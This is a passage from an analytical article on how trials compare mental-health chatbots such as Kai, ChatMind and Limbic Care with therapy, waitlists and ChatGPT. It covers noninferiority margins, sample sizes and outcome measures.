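On the GAD-7, students who used Kai improved by 2.17 points more than those in group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than those on the waitlist (1.65 to 2.65). Students in group therapy therefore improved by 0.02 points less than those on the waitlist, so B was about zero for anxiety.

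A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports the average scores. It seems to analyze the same trial with 977 students.

| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 before | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| GAD-7 after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| PHQ-9 before | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
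| PHQ-9 after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by about 1.2 points both in group therapy and on the waitlist. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Preventing that is a real benefit, but because group therapy did no better than the waitlist, comparing Kai with it adds no evidence beyond the waitlist comparison. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that students responded better to Kai than to in-person group therapy. This is accurate, but most readers will take it to mean that Kai worked better than an effective treatment.

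It isn't clear why the group therapy failed to relieve anxiety. Poor attendance or careless delivery is an unlikely explanation, because students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average and, by the researchers' own checks, the psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned content. The size of the groups may have mattered, since 90 minutes shared among 20 students leaves each four or five minutes. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the lead author suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students because the trial took place during a long period of stress and uncertainty in Israel.

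If Shoshani is right, constancy clearly failed, because a therapy that may well relieve anxiety elsewhere did not do so in this trial. Without the waitlist group, readers would not have known this and would have concluded that Kai had outperformed an effective treatment. And if students using Kai had got worse at the same rate as those in group therapy, researchers could have concluded from a two-group trial that Kai was noninferior for anxiety when neither treatment had done anything.

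For depression, group therapy did beat the waitlist, by 1.25 points on the PHQ-9 (0.61 to 1.90). That effect is small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, but it makes the group a usable benchmark. Kai did 0.65 points better than group therapy, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30. Shoshani and colleagues did not count this difference as significant because the P value was 0.046 and they had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 to account for testing five outcomes.

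HCPLive used "matches" and "comparable" to describe this nonsignificant difference, which was not tested against a noninferiority margin. In the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the researchers predicted that Kai's effectiveness would be "comparable to or exceed" that of therapy, but they did not define "comparable". The protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), also has no margin, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized difference.

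Kai would have passed with any margin, because even the worst end of the interval is very slightly in its favor. The data on depression are therefore stronger than the word "comparable" suggests. They show that after 12 weeks Kai was no worse than a large weekly group that relieved mild depression a little. Three months later, it was doubtful whether group therapy was still better than the waitlist. Its advantage was 0.93 points, with an interval that included zero (−0.11 to 1.97), and only 629 of the 977 students were still answering the questionnaires.

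There is also a conflict of interest, because Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. According to the registration, the investigators initiated the study and received no outside funding. A research assistant with no ties to the company carried out the randomization, and the people who analyzed the data did not know which group was which. These precautions don't cover the design of the comparison. Researchers with a stake in the chatbot also designed the human therapy, and a weak therapy group makes the chatbot look good. Nothing suggests that they weakened it on purpose, but an independent team could have designed and run that part of the trial.

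Another weakness is that the trial's hypotheses became public only after it had started. According to the two papers, the trial began on April 1, 2025, and data collection began on April 10, but ISRCTN did not register the trial until May 12. The second paper nevertheless calls it preregistered.

Outside researchers also doubted the size of the benefit. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist, told The Washington Times (2026) that despite the numerical improvement it was unclear whether people "actually feel less depressed or feel less anxious". However, HCPLive reports that 57.9% of the Kai students who began with clinical levels of anxiety fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. Shoshani was more careful than the headlines, saying the result should not be framed as AI being "better than therapy".

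The protocol also includes a second experiment, in which students would receive Kai, weekly individual counseling or a place on a waitlist. Individual counseling is much closer to what people mean by "a therapist". But the planned total was 164 students, or about 55 per group, so the 95% interval for the difference between Kai and the counselors would extend about 0.37 standard deviations each way. That is nearly 2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. Even with no dropout, Kai would have to do at least about as well as the counselors to pass a 2-point margin.

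### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Many people who might use a therapy chatbot can already talk to a general one for free. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from Palacký University in the Czech Republic, tested whether the specialized product adds anything. It included 147 English-speaking adults, mostly from North America, who were not in psychiatric treatment.

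For three weeks, 44 of them used ChatMind, an app with a generative chatbot designed to deliver solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist asks what the person wants to change and helps them find a small step toward it. Another 60 used the ordinary ChatGPT app, which then ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier. The researchers told this group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week. The remaining 43 people only filled in questionnaires.

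Depression on the PHQ-9 improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the assessment-only group (0.47 standard deviations), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (0.44 standard deviations). Neither chatbot produced a significant benefit on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire.

ChatMind did better than ChatGPT by 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, with a 95% interval from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. Within that range, ChatMind's therapeutic design could double the benefit of an ordinary chatbot or remove nearly all of it. The pilot therefore does not show that the two chatbots are equally good, and Kuta and colleagues presented their findings as preliminary. They had based their sample size on a very large effect, 1.24 standard deviations, from a trial of therapy by humans. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two chatbots, they would have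 needed about 400 people in each group.

The evidence that either chatbot worked is also weaker than it appears. The P value for ChatMind against the control group was 0.046 after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, it would have been about 0.09. They left the ChatGPT result uncorrected because they had not planned that comparison.

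Participants' expectations could explain some of the benefit in both groups. The researchers recruited some participants through VOS, a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and most participants viewed AI favorably at the start. Everyone got access to ChatMind after the three weeks, so the "assessment-only" group was in practice a waitlist.

Even so, the design is more informative than a comparison with a waitlist alone. With only ChatMind and the control group, the same data would have been reported as showing that solution-focused AI therapy reduces depression by nearly half a standard deviation. But ChatGPT, which had no therapeutic program, produced almost the same reduction. More people also completed all nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). Kuta and colleagues suggest that the promo code ChatMind required and its more rigid sessions may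 have put people off.

### When a waitlist is a fair comparison

The best argument for comparing a chatbot with a waitlist is that many people have no therapist. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level problems do not seek professional help, and that minimally adequate treatment reaches only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones. People who do seek help often wait more than three months. For these people, the fair comparison is with the care they have now, which is often none.

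*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* randomized 76 patients in London who were already waiting for Talking Therapies, the English health service's program for depression and anxiety. Two-thirds got Wysa, a mental health chatbot, while they waited. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The study lost 30 of its 76 patients, so it cannot rule out a useful benefit, but its result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot will beat a waitlist.

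Waiting in a trial also differs from having no care. People on a trial's waitlist know that treatment is coming and may put off looking for help elsewhere, which would make the chatbot look better than it would against people who had not been promised treatment. People outside trials can now also turn to general chatbots. Shoshani and colleagues cite a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 85% of people who used generative AI had used it for personal purposes, many of them to discuss relationships or emotional well-being. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. This keeps other chatbots from affecting the comparison, but it also measures the benefit against a situation that fewer and fewer people are in. If the control group is free to use ChatGPT, researchers should at least record how many did.

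The argument from lack of access fails if the chatbot changes who seeks care. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, as the researchers had predicted in the registration. Some of those students may have felt better and no longer needed therapy, but others may have settled for Kai when a therapist would have helped them more. A comparison with a waitlist cannot measure the benefit that this second group gave up by using Kai instead of therapy.

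## Setting the margin and the sample size

The 2-point margin in the earlier PHQ-9 examples was an illustration. The FDA's guidance for drug trials describes a two-step method for setting a real one.

Researchers first estimate how much the established treatment adds over a placebo or no treatment, an amount the FDA calls M1. They pool the earlier trials that made this comparison and use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval instead of the average. They do this because a new treatment that does nothing can pass if M1 is larger than the benefit the established treatment provides in the new trial.

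Researchers then decide how much of M1, the assumed benefit of the existing treatment, patients could acceptably lose. The FDA calls this amount M2, and it is the trial's margin. M2 is a clinical judgment, but it can never be larger than M1. In trials of heart drugs, researchers usually set it at half of M1. Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the low end of the estimate was 2.1. A newer drug, reteplase, had to rule out losing more than half of that lower figure, or 1.05 points. It did, and the FDA approved it. The FDA acknowledges that half is a common choice partly because showing that a drug keeps more of the benefit would take impractically large trials.

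### An example on the PHQ-9

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who had CBT in earlier trials ended up 3 points lower on the PHQ-9 than untreated people, with a 95% interval from 2 to 4. M1 is then 2 points. If researchers decide that a chatbot must keep at least half of that benefit, M2 is 1 point. They then run a trial comparing the chatbot with CBT, and compare the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in scores (chatbot minus CBT) with M1 and M2.

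| 95% interval (chatbot minus therapist) | Rules out a 1-point loss (M2)? | Rules out a 2-point loss (M1)? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes | The chatbot keeps at least half of the benefit |
| −1.0 to 1.4 | No | Yes | The chatbot has some benefit, but may have lost more than half of CBT's |
| −1.1 to 2.9 | No | No | No evidence that the chatbot works |

The interval from −1.0 to 1.4 passed the 2-point margin in earlier examples. It fails here because 2 points is all the benefit that CBT can be relied on to provide, so the margin has to be smaller. The FDA would be strict about M1 and more flexible about M2. A trial that planned to rule out a 50% loss of CBT's benefit but ruled out only a 52% loss might still be acceptable, since the treatment would clearly have some effect.

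All three readings rely on the constancy assumption, so they hold only if CBT works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones.

This method is cautious because it uses the unfavorable ends of two intervals, one from the old trials and one from the new trial. The FDA also describes a synthesis method, which combines both sets of data in one calculation. For the interval from −1.0 to 1.4, the observed difference is 0.2 points, so the chatbot's estimated benefit over no treatment is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points. That is 1.3 points more than half of CBT's average benefit. The uncertainty in that figure is also 1.3 points (the square root of 1.2² + 0.5²), so the chatbot exactly meets the threshold under the synthesis method, whereas it misses by 0.4 points under the first method. The synthesis method needs fewer participants but offers less protection if therapy has become less effective. The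 FDA prefers the stricter method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2.

### Why M1 is hard to know for therapy

The FDA's guidance lists depression and anxiety among conditions for which noninferiority trials may be uninformative. Even well-designed trials of effective drugs for these conditions often fail to show a difference from placebo, so researchers can't assume that the established treatment would have beaten a placebo in any particular trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comments until May 2026, advises against two-group noninferiority trials in such areas. It recommends adding a placebo group or, if that isn't feasible, trying to show that the new treatment is better than the established one.

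Estimates of what therapy adds also vary widely. *A German climbing study on depression*, the protocol for a trial comparing indoor climbing therapy with group CBT, cites effects for group CBT of 0.4, 0.68 and 1.3 standard deviations. Half of each is 0.2, 0.34 and 0.65, or about 1, 1.7 and 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. The researchers sensibly planned to use the two smaller margins, but they also planned to use an "established" PHQ-9 margin of 1.9 points, the same as in the English trial of junior mental health workers. That margin is 0.38 standard deviations, so if CBT adds only 0.4, a treatment could lose almost all of the benefit and still pass. The FDA's M1 would be smaller than the effects cited, because they are averages and not the lower ends of confidence intervals.

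Part of the variation comes from the control groups, and a developer who wants a wide margin could take M1 from waitlist trials. A developer could also leave out trials in which therapy failed, which is why the FDA asks researchers to include all relevant trials. Few of the trials are of high quality. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority testing in psychotherapy research*, cite a review that found only 11 trials of CBT for depression and 21 for anxiety disorders with a low risk of bias.

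Researchers can also get the calculation wrong. *Blended versus face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy for severe fatigue* describes a trial in people with multiple sclerosis. In an earlier trial, CBT had reduced fatigue by 6.67 points more than consultations with a nurse, with a confidence interval from 2.70 to 10.68. The FDA's method would give an M1 of 2.70 and, if blended therapy had to preserve half of that effect, a margin of 1.35. The researchers instead subtracted 1.35 from the average effect and set the margin at 5.32. Blended therapy could have lost about 80% of CBT's average benefit and stayed within that margin.

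### How large a loss is too large?

Even if researchers agreed on M1, they would still disagree about M2. In 2018, claims that psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past relationships and unconscious conflicts affect a person, works as well as CBT led to a public dispute over M2. Rief and Hofmann (2018) argued in *Some problems with non-inferiority tests in psychotherapy research* that the usual margins are much too wide. A meta-analysis by Steinert and colleagues had used a margin of 0.25 standard deviations. Rief and Hofmann calculated that a therapy could pass this test while keeping only 53% of the average effect of psychological therapy for depression. They proposed that a new treatment should keep at least 90% of the expected effect, which means a margin of 0.05 standard deviations if the expected effect is 0.50.

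Leichsenring and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Steinert analysis, replied that a margin of 0.05 standard deviations is about 0.3 points on the Hamilton scales, which clinicians use to rate depression and anxiety. They considered that difference too small to matter to anyone. Testing for it would also take 6,281 people in each group. They added that margins in psychotherapy research had ranged from 0.24 to 0.60, and that the median margin in 332 medical trials was 0.50.

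The objection about clinical importance is strong. The other two are weaker, because a common margin is not necessarily a good one and an impractical trial is not a reason to accept a worse treatment. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency takes the same position as Rief and Hofmann on impractical trials. It says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, researchers should admit this and not pick an "arbitrary achievable margin".

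The 90% rule also has a technical problem because Rief and Hofmann base it on the uncontrolled effect, the change from before treatment to after, which includes improvement that would have happened anyway. For Therabot users, a tenth of the total fall in PHQ-9 scores at eight weeks is 0.79 points, or about a fifth of their 3.71-point advantage over the waitlist.

In a second paper, *The limitations of equivalence and non-inferiority trials* (2018), Rief and Hofmann argued that clinicians cannot ethically recommend a therapy that falls 10% or 20% short of the best available one. That argument goes too far as a general rule. They put the typical response rate for CBT at 53%, so nearly half of patients need something else, and a slightly less effective treatment may help some of them. Their objection is much stronger when a clinic replaces the better treatment with the weaker one for all its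 patients.

The two sides also disagreed about what the Steinert analysis had found. Psychodynamic therapy did worse than CBT by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.24. Rief and Hofmann called this a significant disadvantage, and Leichsenring and colleagues called that reading "simply wrong". The interval supports concluding both that psychodynamic therapy was worse than CBT and that the loss was within the margin of 0.25. But a 95% interval would reach about 0.25.

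Another way to set the margin is to estimate the smallest difference patients would notice. In *What is the threshold for a clinically relevant effect?*, Cuijpers, Turner and colleagues (2014) estimated this difference for depression at 0.24 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, and called their estimate a first, rough attempt. Leichsenring and colleagues used this figure to defend the 0.25 margin. But a margin is a loss that researchers have decided does not matter, so if 0.24 is the smallest loss that matters, the margin should be below it. The European draft makes the same point.

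Debates about the smallest important difference are usually about whether a treatment is good enough, so a larger number sets a stricter standard. According to *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, critics of antidepressants proposed a cutoff of 0.875 standard deviations, far above the drugs' advantage over placebo of roughly 0.3. Using a larger number as a noninferiority margin makes the trial more lenient. With a margin of 0.875, a treatment could be worse than its comparator by nearly three times an antidepressant's benefit over placebo and still be declared noninferior. A cutoff proposed for judging whether a treatment is good enough therefore should not simply be reused as a noninferiority margin.

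Another limitation of studies of what patients notice is that they measure change within a person, whereas a margin applies to the difference between two group averages. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 1,122 people in two depression trials to estimate, for different levels of starting severity, the fall in score at which a patient had an even chance of reporting that they felt better. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) reports on 400 patients followed in UK primary care for the same purpose. An average loss of 1 point could mean that everyone did 1 point worse with the chatbot, or that one person in ten did 10 points worse, and a clinic would be right to treat these very differently.

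A chatbot's low price and availability at night could justify a wider margin, because the FDA allows a larger M2 for a treatment that has been shown to have an important advantage. The European draft rejects a wider margin based on advantages that researchers merely assume when planning the trial, and suggests testing them as separate outcomes. This seems the better approach for chatbots, because a clinic may gain most of the savings while patients bear the loss of benefit. The draft also recommends consulting patient representatives about what loss is acceptable. By contrast, *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs. Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing*, a commentary on a panic disorder trial, criticizes the researchers for justifying most of their margins only by saying that clinical experts had determined them.

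### What a margin of 0.50 allows

Norwood, Moghaddam and colleagues (2018), in *Working alliance and outcome effectiveness in videoconferencing psychotherapy*, reviewed 12 studies of video therapy and used a margin of 0.50 standard deviations. In their analysis, a negative number means video did worse than in-person therapy.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Result with a margin of 0.50 | Result with a margin of 0.24 |
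|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | −0.03 | −0.45 to 0.40 | Noninferior | Inconclusive |
| Working alliance | −0.30 | −0.67 to 0.07 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Norwood and colleagues described the working alliance (also called the therapeutic alliance) as inferior over video, but the confidence interval includes both zero and losses beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

The symptom result met the noninferiority margin, but a margin of 0.50 allows a large loss. It equals 2.5 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5, about twice the smallest difference that Cuijpers and colleagues thought would matter. If therapy adds 0.4 standard deviations over a control group, the lowest of the estimates for group CBT, then video calls with no therapeutic benefit would fall within the margin. The 2018 data could not rule this out, because the interval reached a loss of 0.45. The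 evidence for video therapy is now much better, and the result of the later review by Zandieh and colleagues would meet even a margin of 0.24.

A margin set in standard deviations also allows a larger difference in points when patients' scores vary more. In *Music Therapy Versus Cognitive Behavioral Therapy via Telehealth for Anxiety*, a trial with cancer survivors, the margin was 0.35 standard deviations. This equaled 1.20 points on the anxiety scale at week 8 and 1.28 points at week 26, because the scores had become more spread out. The change was small, but a much more varied group of patients would make the test noticeably easier for the new treatment to pass. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the margin in points before the trial.

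### How many people a trial needs

The margin largely determines the size of the trial. The upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference. The observed difference also varies by chance, so a trial of two equally good treatments needs some extra room to have a good chance of passing. For a 90% chance (90% power), the extra room is 1.28 standard errors. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). If the margin δ has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, the formula for n is:

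**n per group = 2(Zα + Zβ)²σ² / δ²**

Zα is 1.96 here, which corresponds to a 2.5% risk of passing a treatment whose true loss equals the margin. Zβ is 1.28.

With a standard deviation of 5.14 points on the GAD-7 and a margin of 1.8 points, which Palmer and colleagues used in the ieso study, a trial needs 2 × 3.24² × 5.14² / 1.8², or 172 people per group after rounding up. With a margin of 0.9 points, it needs 685 per group. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

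The sample sizes for other margins are as follows, again with 90% power and before any allowance for dropout. The PHQ-9 points are based on an assumed standard deviation of 5.

| Margin in standard deviations | PHQ-9 points | People per group | Where the margin comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 84 | Norwood and colleagues |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 234 | The Stockholm team's work on AI feedback |
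| 0.24 | 1.2 | 365 | Smallest difference that matters, from Cuijpers and colleagues |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 525 | Half of a CBT effect of 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 8,399 | Rief and Hofmann's proposal |

Most psychotherapy trials are much smaller than this. *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder*, the protocol for a trial with 237 patients, gives the usual size of comparative trials as 30 to 50 people per group. With 50 per group, a trial has 90% power only if the margin is about 0.65 standard deviations or wider. The Kai trial, with about 330 students per group, was large enough for a margin of 0.25, but the researchers did not set one.

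Researchers have nevertheless declared noninferiority after very small trials. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* reanalyzes a trial that compared internet CBT (32 people) with group CBT (33 people). The margin was 2 points on a depression scale, or about 0.22 standard deviations. Because both groups had improved, the original researchers concluded that internet CBT was noninferior. With groups that small, the 95% interval extends more than 4 points either side of the observed difference, so internet CBT would have had to beat group CBT by more than 2 points to show noninferiority. For this margin, the formula gives about 419 people per group.

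The sample size also depends on σ, which researchers have to guess in advance. *A pragmatic randomised controlled trial assessing the non-inferiority of counselling for depression*, the protocol for a trial of counselling against CBT, reports data from a therapy service in Sheffield, where the standard deviation of the change in PHQ-9 scores was 6.9. With 6.9 instead of 5, a 1-point margin requires 1,000 people per group instead of 525. Adjusting for starting scores reduces the number needed by a quarter if those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores.

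The formula also assumes that the two treatments are equally good. If the chatbot is slightly worse, the difference uses up part of the margin. With a margin of 1.8 GAD-7 points and a true difference of 0.5, only 1.3 points remain, so the trial needs 329 people per group instead of 172. A small true difference is quite plausible, even between human therapies. In one set of Sheffield data, CBT patients improved 1 point more on the PHQ-9 than counselling patients. An earlier set showed no significant difference, and the estimate favored counselling by half a point.

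Most of the cost of a chatbot trial is paying therapists. At 12 sessions each, 525 therapy patients need 6,300 sessions, while extra chatbot users cost little. Researchers can therefore assign two people to the chatbot for every one assigned to a therapist. The trial with a 1-point margin would then need 394 therapy patients and 788 chatbot users, which is more people in total but a quarter fewer therapy patients.

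### Losses that add up

Researchers can also chain noninferiority trials together. They might show that video therapy is noninferior to in-person therapy, then that typed therapy is noninferior to video, and finally that a chatbot is noninferior to typed therapy. If each trial has a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, the losses could add up, leaving the chatbot almost 0.9 standard deviations worse than in-person therapy. That is almost 4.5 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5, and more than the benefit of CBT in two of the three estimates cited in the climbing protocol.

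A loss that large is very unlikely to go unnoticed, since a treatment whose true loss equals the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing each trial. Smaller losses are more likely to be missed. If the true loss at each step is 0.1 standard deviations and each trial has 234 people per group, each treatment has about a 58% chance of passing, and all three pass about one time in five. The chatbot would then be 0.3 standard deviations worse than in-person therapy, which is more than Cuijpers and colleagues' smallest important difference, even though every trial was properly done.

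Leichsenring and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.23 standard deviations as a margin that protects against this kind of decline, but with any single margin, small losses can still add up over a long enough chain of trials. It is better to compare each new treatment with the original one, as Palmer and colleagues did when they compared the ieso program with face-to-face as well as typed CBT. The face-to-face comparison does not depend on how well typed therapy works. A randomized trial could also include both kinds of therapy.

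If researchers can only afford to compare a chatbot with remote therapy, they should reduce the margin by the amount that remote therapy may be worse than in-person therapy. Suppose the largest acceptable loss compared with in-person therapy is 1 point on the PHQ-9. The review by Zandieh and colleagues does not rule out that remote therapy is worse by up to 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.6 points. That leaves a margin of 0.4 points for the chatbot, which would require about 3,300 people per group.

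## Choosing the outcomes

A 1-point margin on the PHQ-9 protects patients only if the PHQ-9 can detect a 1-point loss in the trial's participants. An insensitive measure makes it harder for a developer to show a benefit in a superiority trial, but in a noninferiority trial it hides the loss that the trial is meant to detect, so an inferior chatbot may pass. Acierno, Muzzy and Hernandez-Tejada (2015), in *Innovative Service Delivery for Secondary Prevention of PTSD*, describe the same reversal in data analysis, where choices that are conservative in a superiority trial become lenient in a noninferiority trial.

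Recruiting people with mild symptoms can hide a chatbot's inferiority to therapy. In a hypothetical case, therapy can lower PHQ-9 scores by up to 8 points and a chatbot by up to 5. People who start at 16 end at 8 with the therapist and 11 with the chatbot, a gap of 3 points. People who start at 6 end at 0 and 1, a gap of only 1 point, because scores can't go below zero. The students in the Kai trial started at about 7 or 8 on both questionnaires, which left little room for a better treatment to produce a larger improvement.

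Random errors in a yes-or-no outcome also shrink the measured difference between groups. If 50% of therapy patients and 35% of chatbot users recover, but interviewers misjudge one person in five at random, the recorded rates will be about 50% and 41%. The 15-point loss then looks like a 9-point loss, and a large enough trial with a 10-point margin could find the chatbot noninferior.

Random error in a questionnaire score widens the confidence interval without shrinking the average difference between groups in points, so noninferiority is harder to show when the margin is set in points. A margin set in standard deviations grows with the random error, which is another reason to set the margin in points.

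### Interviewers and questionnaires

Patients can rate their own symptoms, or an interviewer who doesn't know which treatment they received can do the rating. Blinding the interviewer keeps the interviewer's opinion of AI out of the score. But the interviewer still has to rely on answers from patients who aren't blinded, and their expectations about AI can bias those answers in either direction.

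Blinding also protects less in a noninferiority trial than in a superiority trial. An interviewer who doesn't know which group each participant is in can't favor one group, but one who expects everybody to improve can score everybody generously, which narrows the measured difference between the groups. Training interviewers and checking recordings of their interviews reduce this risk.

The trials of video therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) used both kinds of measure. Morland and colleagues (2014) treated 125 male veterans in Hawaii with cognitive processing therapy, which teaches patients to examine and change unhelpful beliefs. Working in pairs, the same therapists led both in-person and video groups through 12 sessions in six weeks.

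The main outcome was the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale, an interview that rates the frequency and intensity of each symptom. The assessors had no part in the treatment and did not know which version each patient had received. They interviewed patients before, during and just after treatment, and again three and six months later. The noninferiority margin was 10 points, or about 0.5 standard deviations.

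Video was noninferior at all three assessments after treatment. Average scores fell from 72.0 to 55.6 with video and from 68.9 to 58.7 in person. The in-person group improved by about 10 points, the same as the margin, so video therapy with no effect would have been only about 10 points worse. The data rule out most of that loss. A rough calculation from the averages after treatment gives a 95% interval from 11 points better with video to 5 points worse. The interval would be wider if the calculation accounted for patients being treated in groups.

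Ronald Acierno's team tested prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients gradually confront the memories and situations they have been avoiding. In *A non-inferiority trial of Prolonged Exposure for posttraumatic stress disorder* (2017), 132 veterans received it either over video at home or in person. Video was noninferior to in-person therapy on PTSD symptoms just after treatment and three and six months later, but on depression only at six months.

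In an earlier trial with 52 veterans, which Acierno also worked on, the results for PTSD depended on who rated the symptoms. Yuen, Gros and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Home‐Based Telehealth Versus In‐Person Prolonged Exposure*, reported that video and in-person therapy had similar results on PTSD as rated by clinicians, but that the results were inconclusive for PTSD and depression as rated by patients. The clinicians may have missed a difference that patients felt, or the patient questionnaires may have been noisier, and the trial was too small to determine which.

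Later summaries can omit these distinctions. *Review of the current empirical literature on using videoconferencing* cites both exposure trials, and a third from Acierno's team, as showing that video was noninferior for PTSD, depression and anxiety. But Yuen's depression result was inconclusive, and the 2017 trial showed noninferiority for depression at only one of three assessments.

The third trial combined exposure with behavioral activation over eight sessions and relied on self-report for its main outcomes. Average scores on the PTSD Checklist fell from 54.5 to 46.5 in person and from 53.5 to 45.1 by video. Acierno and colleagues concluded that video was noninferior, but they supported this with ordinary significance tests (P = 0.754 for PTSD), which can't establish noninferiority. They also cite a correlation of 0.93 between the checklist and the clinician interview. The two measures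 therefore rank patients in nearly the same order, but they could still give different results for a small difference between two treatments, which is what a noninferiority trial has to rule out.

A chatbot trial should use a blinded interview as well as a questionnaire, and the chatbot should have to be noninferior on both. Interviewers can work by phone and ask participants not to mention their treatment. At the end, the interviewers can guess each person's group to check whether the blinding held.

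### Time spent with the app

Chatbot developers often report how much people use their product, since software records use automatically and effects on use tend to be large. Researchers at Limbic, a British company that makes mental health AI, measured both use and symptoms in a trial reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 540 American adults online, all with raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 of them had access to Limbic Care, a generative AI app that talks users through CBT exercises and offers open conversation. The other 218 had a digital workbook with the same CBT material. The researchers excluded nine people in the workbook group who had been exposed to both products.

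Engagement and symptoms were both primary outcomes.

| Outcome over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People spent nearly four times as long with the app as with the workbook but improved no more. The workbook group's anxiety improved slightly more, though it also started about a point higher. In the researchers' model, the confidence intervals for the difference between the groups over the six weeks stayed within 1 point in either direction on both questionnaires.

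This is a fairly precise result, but it can't show that the app works because the trial had no untreated group. Both groups may have improved through regression to the mean. McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores fell more than they usually do in waitlist groups. But the waitlist group in the Therabot trial, which had a higher starting score, improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks.

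The researchers first planned a noninferiority trial but analyzed it as a superiority trial. They also replaced one of their registered outcomes, completion of the therapy, with minutes of use, because they couldn't track which pages of the workbook people had read. Completion would have been closer to what matters. Minutes partly reflect the format, because working through an exercise in conversation takes longer than reading it. Also, about 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook, so the software missed some of their reading.

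The researchers also found that people who used either product for longer than the median improved faster, by about 0.15 points a week on the GAD-7. They took this as a sign that the material helped. But people who are more motivated or already recovering may choose to use an app more. The randomized comparison avoids this problem, and in it 45 extra minutes of use led to no additional improvement.

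A substitute outcome has to do more than correlate with recovery. Let S be the amount by which the chatbot falls short of its comparison group on the substitute, and let β be the number of symptom points that patients lose for each unit of shortfall. Let R be any difference in symptoms that arises in other ways. Then the difference in symptom scores, D, is:

**D = βS + R**

A trial that measures only the substitute outcome gives an estimate of S. To conclude anything about D, researchers also need to know β from earlier randomized trials and have good reason to think that R is small. If the substitute is engagement, they need evidence that people recover more when a product causes them to spend more time on therapy. In the Limbic trial, S was strongly in the app's favor and D was close to zero, so either the extra minutes did nothing or something else about the app canceled their benefit.

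Engagement data are still useful for interpreting a trial. If people hardly opened the chatbot, a poor result says little about its therapeutic content.

### Grading the session

Another substitute is to have experts grade a conversation as they would grade a trainee's. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), another Limbic study, did this for live therapy sessions with 227 people. Some talked to an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), some to a licensed CBT therapist, and some to one of those models with Limbic's added software, which assesses what the user writes and steers the model's replies.

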